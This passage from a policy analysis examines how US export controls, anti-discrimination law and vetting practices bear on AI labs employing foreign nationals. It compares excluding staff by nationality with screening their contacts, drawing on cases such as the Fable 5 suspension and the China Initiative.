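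A lab can freely share technology that isn't on the control list. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put some model weights on the list, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). However, a model that isn't on the list can still produce controlled information on request. For example, when a lab tests whether an unreleased model can help with chemical or biological weapons, the answers might themselves be controlled, according to an article in Just Security. US policy is to deny licences for sharing military technical data with Chinese nationals, so the article predicts that labs will keep them out of such tests but not away from models in general.

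The government can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes these "is informed" letters as an increasingly common tool and says Nvidia received one about chip exports to China. On 12 June 2026 a letter to Anthropic barred foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't sort its customers by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

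R Street Institute's *The Fable fiasco* argues that the deemed-export provision made compliance "completely impossible" for Anthropic. The argument is persuasive for customers, who sign up with an email address, but less so for employees, because American employers must check every new hire's right to work and so know who is a citizen or permanent resident. Anthropic could probably have locked out its foreign staff, but it would have lost their work, and Rozenshtein points out that they might have included the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

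Anti-discrimination law limits the nationality rules a lab may adopt on its own initiative. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits employers from rejecting people because of national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits them from rejecting citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum because of citizenship status, unless another law or a government contract requires it. General Motors paid $365,000 in a 2023 settlement after the Justice Department found that the company's export checks had put unnecessary demands on workers who weren't US citizens.

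Applied to the three invented engineers, the rules come out as follows.

| | Li, Chinese citizen in Shanghai | Chen, Chinese citizen in San Francisco on a temporary visa | Miller, US citizen with in-laws in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to bulk data on Americans | Only with federal security measures | Allowed | Allowed |
| Access to export-controlled technology | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Allowed |
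| Protection from national-origin bias | Generally none under US law | Yes | Yes |
| Protection from citizenship bias | None | None under the immigration law | Yes |

A lab can therefore reserve a job for citizens and others with protected status more easily than it can exclude Chinese people in particular, which would invite a national-origin discrimination claim. None of these laws covers family ties such as Miller's in-laws. A lab may ask everyone in a sensitive job about foreign contacts, but it takes a legal risk if it asks only people with Chinese names.

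### Staff in foreign offices

The labs publish very little about which offices have staff with access to weights or users' conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Europe and Asia but none in mainland China, so they have avoided the problem Zoom originally had with staff there. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a rule that confined secrets to the United States would deny its leadership access to them.

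OpenAI has let at least one researcher work from abroad. Kai Chen, a Canadian who had helped build GPT-4.5 and lived in the United States for 12 years, was denied a green card in April 2025 and planned to work remotely from Vancouver, according to The San Francisco Standard's *“One of the best AI researchers” was denied a Green Card* (2025). OpenAI thought the paperwork might have been the problem. It isn't clear whether her access changed when she left the country.

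Microsoft's work for the Defense Department is better evidence of what can go wrong. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that the company used engineers in China to help maintain the department's computer systems, with American "digital escorts" supervising them. The escorts had security clearances but often lacked the skill to tell whether the engineers' commands were safe. Supervision by someone of the right nationality is of little use if that person can't understand what they are approving. Microsoft said within days of the report that it would stop using China-based engineers on those systems.

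In 2024 Microsoft took a different approach with some of its other staff in China, offering to move several hundred cloud and AI employees to countries including the United States and Australia. It didn't describe the offer as a security measure, but relocation puts an employee beyond the direct control of the Chinese police without requiring him to change nationality or give up his career, though it doesn't protect relatives who stay behind.

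### The case for excluding foreign nationals

Several Trump administration officials have called employing Chinese nationals at AI and technology companies a national security vulnerability and alleged that some of these employees pass secrets to Beijing, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. In March 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told a court that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the concerns behind the department's dispute with the company. After Alfozan's arrest, Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril and the investor Shaun Maguire urged the industry to focus on hiring Americans.

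The best argument for their position concerns algorithmic secrets. A researcher can carry a method away in his memory, so choosing who learns it is one of the few protections a lab has. A hostile government can also find relatives to threaten much more easily when the researcher is one of its own citizens, and it can appeal to a patriotism it spent years teaching. A lab can't measure either kind of pressure in an interview. If one leak could give a rival state a method worth billions of dollars, a cautious employer might accept a good deal of unfairness to prevent it.

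Alfozan's stated plans give this argument some support. According to Infobae, he said in a podcast that Mohammed bin Salman had inspired him to stay in Silicon Valley and build skills to use when he eventually went home. Many expatriates have similar plans and carry them out legally, but a lab that shares its best ideas with someone who expects to join a foreign state's project should expect some of those ideas to go with that person.

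The officials have not published figures on how often foreign or American staff at labs pass on secrets. The known cases can't show which group does so more often, because investigators who watch Chinese employees more closely will catch more of them, even if others steal just as often.

### The case for recruiting them

Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, made the opposite argument at an event on Capitol Hill in April 2026. She called the company's foreign hires a strategic national asset and proposed a fast track to citizenship for them. She estimated that a significant share of OpenAI's staff were not US citizens and that only half of the world's 300 leading AI researchers were American. OpenAI would benefit from easier hiring, but it does depend on foreign staff.

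Just Security cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. This category is much broader than foreign nationals because it includes people who became citizens long ago. MacroPolo, a former think-tank project on China, studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions had first degrees from China and 37 percent from the United States. A Chinese degree doesn't prove Chinese citizenship, but based on these figures, a lab that stopped hiring people from China would probably exclude a large part of its field.

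Researchers turned away because of their nationality would not stop doing research. A Chinese engineer could legally take his skills to a Chinese company, which would gain them without any spying. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues that driving Chinese researchers out could squander the American lead. After Alfozan's arrest, OpenAI staff discussed on the company's messaging system whether the government would press OpenAI to stop hiring foreigners, so the effect on morale began well before any new rule.

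The government has sent mixed signals about foreign talent. Lawfare noted that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, affirmed its value at a July 2025 event but proposed no visa reform to attract it. Rahman reports in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* that Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its positions on AI policy might provoke immigration or visa action against its staff. The company had 219 approved beneficiaries of H-1B skilled-worker visas between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. Engineers who expect to lose their visas have more reason to keep open the option of working in their home country.

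Mulligan's citizenship plan would reduce that insecurity and is a good way to keep talented people. But citizenship is a weak basis for deciding whom to trust with secrets, because a new citizen's relatives could still be pressured and he could still be offered money.

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department has already tried a programme focused on one country, the China Initiative, which it began in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage and related crimes. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted, although many cases were still open. Over time, more of the cases involved academics accused of hiding ties to China on grant forms but not charged with spying.

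Some of those prosecutions failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, in January 2022. The department ended the initiative the following month. Matthew Olsen, who ran its National Security Division, said he had found no sign that bias drove the prosecutions, but that grouping the cases under one label had helped create a harmful perception of bias.

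The department also counted the prosecution of a real spy, Xu Yanjun, among the initiative's cases, although he was arrested before the initiative began. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal jet engine technology from companies including GE Aviation. Xu had arranged for a Chinese-born GE engineer to give a talk in China. The engineer later cooperated with the FBI, which used his contact with Xu to lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him in April 2018. If GE had excluded Chinese-born engineers, it would not have employed the person who made the arrest possible.

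In a survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, published in 2023, 72 percent said they felt unsafe as researchers and 61 percent had considered leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, and not everyone who considers leaving will go. Still, a security programme that makes researchers want to leave defeats its purpose. Fear could also discourage employees from telling a lab what it most needs to know, such as that someone from their home country has been asking about their work.

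### Excluding 1,500 people

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,500 are foreign nationals, and that four of its five insiders are foreign nationals. With these invented figures, one in 375 foreign employees is an insider, compared with one in 3,500 of the others. Foreign nationals are then more than nine times as likely to be insiders, a larger difference than anyone has demonstrated at a real lab.

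Excluding all 1,500 employees, 30 percent of the workforce, would remove four insiders and 1,496 innocent people. It would miss the fifth insider, who has an American passport. The hypothetical alarm in the earlier example also caught four of five insiders, but it flagged only about 50 honest employees, who would face questions and keep their jobs.

The exclusion would also work less well if foreign governments responded by recruiting Americans. If they replaced two of the four lost insiders this way, the company would have three insiders.

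The case for exclusion is stronger for a short list of people with exceptional access. Suppose 50 employees can copy the weights, 15 of them foreign, and insiders are no more common on this list than elsewhere in the company. The chance that the list includes an insider is about 5 percent, and replacing the 15 with Americans would lower it to about 1.4 percent. The company would have to reassign 15 people, almost certainly all innocent, but wouldn't have to fire anyone. Some labs might accept that to protect their most dangerous model, if the law allowed it. A two-person rule would protect the weights from American insiders too, without reassigning anyone.

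### Judging contacts instead of passports

American arms-export rules already contain a more precise test. For some transfers, a company screens employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, ongoing dealings with their agents, or business ties. Just Security proposes that labs adapt this test and vet people according to their access. Most foreign staff would get only basic checks. Those who run weapons or cyber tests would have their contacts reviewed, and the few who can move model weights would get the strictest vetting.

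Such a review would probably have prompted questions to Alfozan about his partnership in a Riyadh fund and his dealings with Saudi officials, although neither is improper. It might have revealed Ding's negotiations with Rongshu if he had disclosed them or the lab had searched Chinese company records. A review limited to foreigners would have missed Abouammo. A lab should therefore review everyone with the same access, including Miller, and repeat the review, since Abouammo hadn't met Binasaker when Twitter hired him.

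California law makes these checks harder. A company that hires an outside investigator must tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these requirements can prevent foreign-influence checks, because a counter-intelligence assessment shouldn't go to the candidate. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive evidence and send the lab only a recommendation about access. That would protect the government's sources, but an engineer could lose his work over a claim he never sees. He would need a right of appeal to someone who can read the evidence.

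In September 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill that would require AI companies that work with the Pentagon to report how they vet staff and manage insider threats. Officials could then compare the labs' practices, which outsiders currently know about mostly from leaks and job advertisements.
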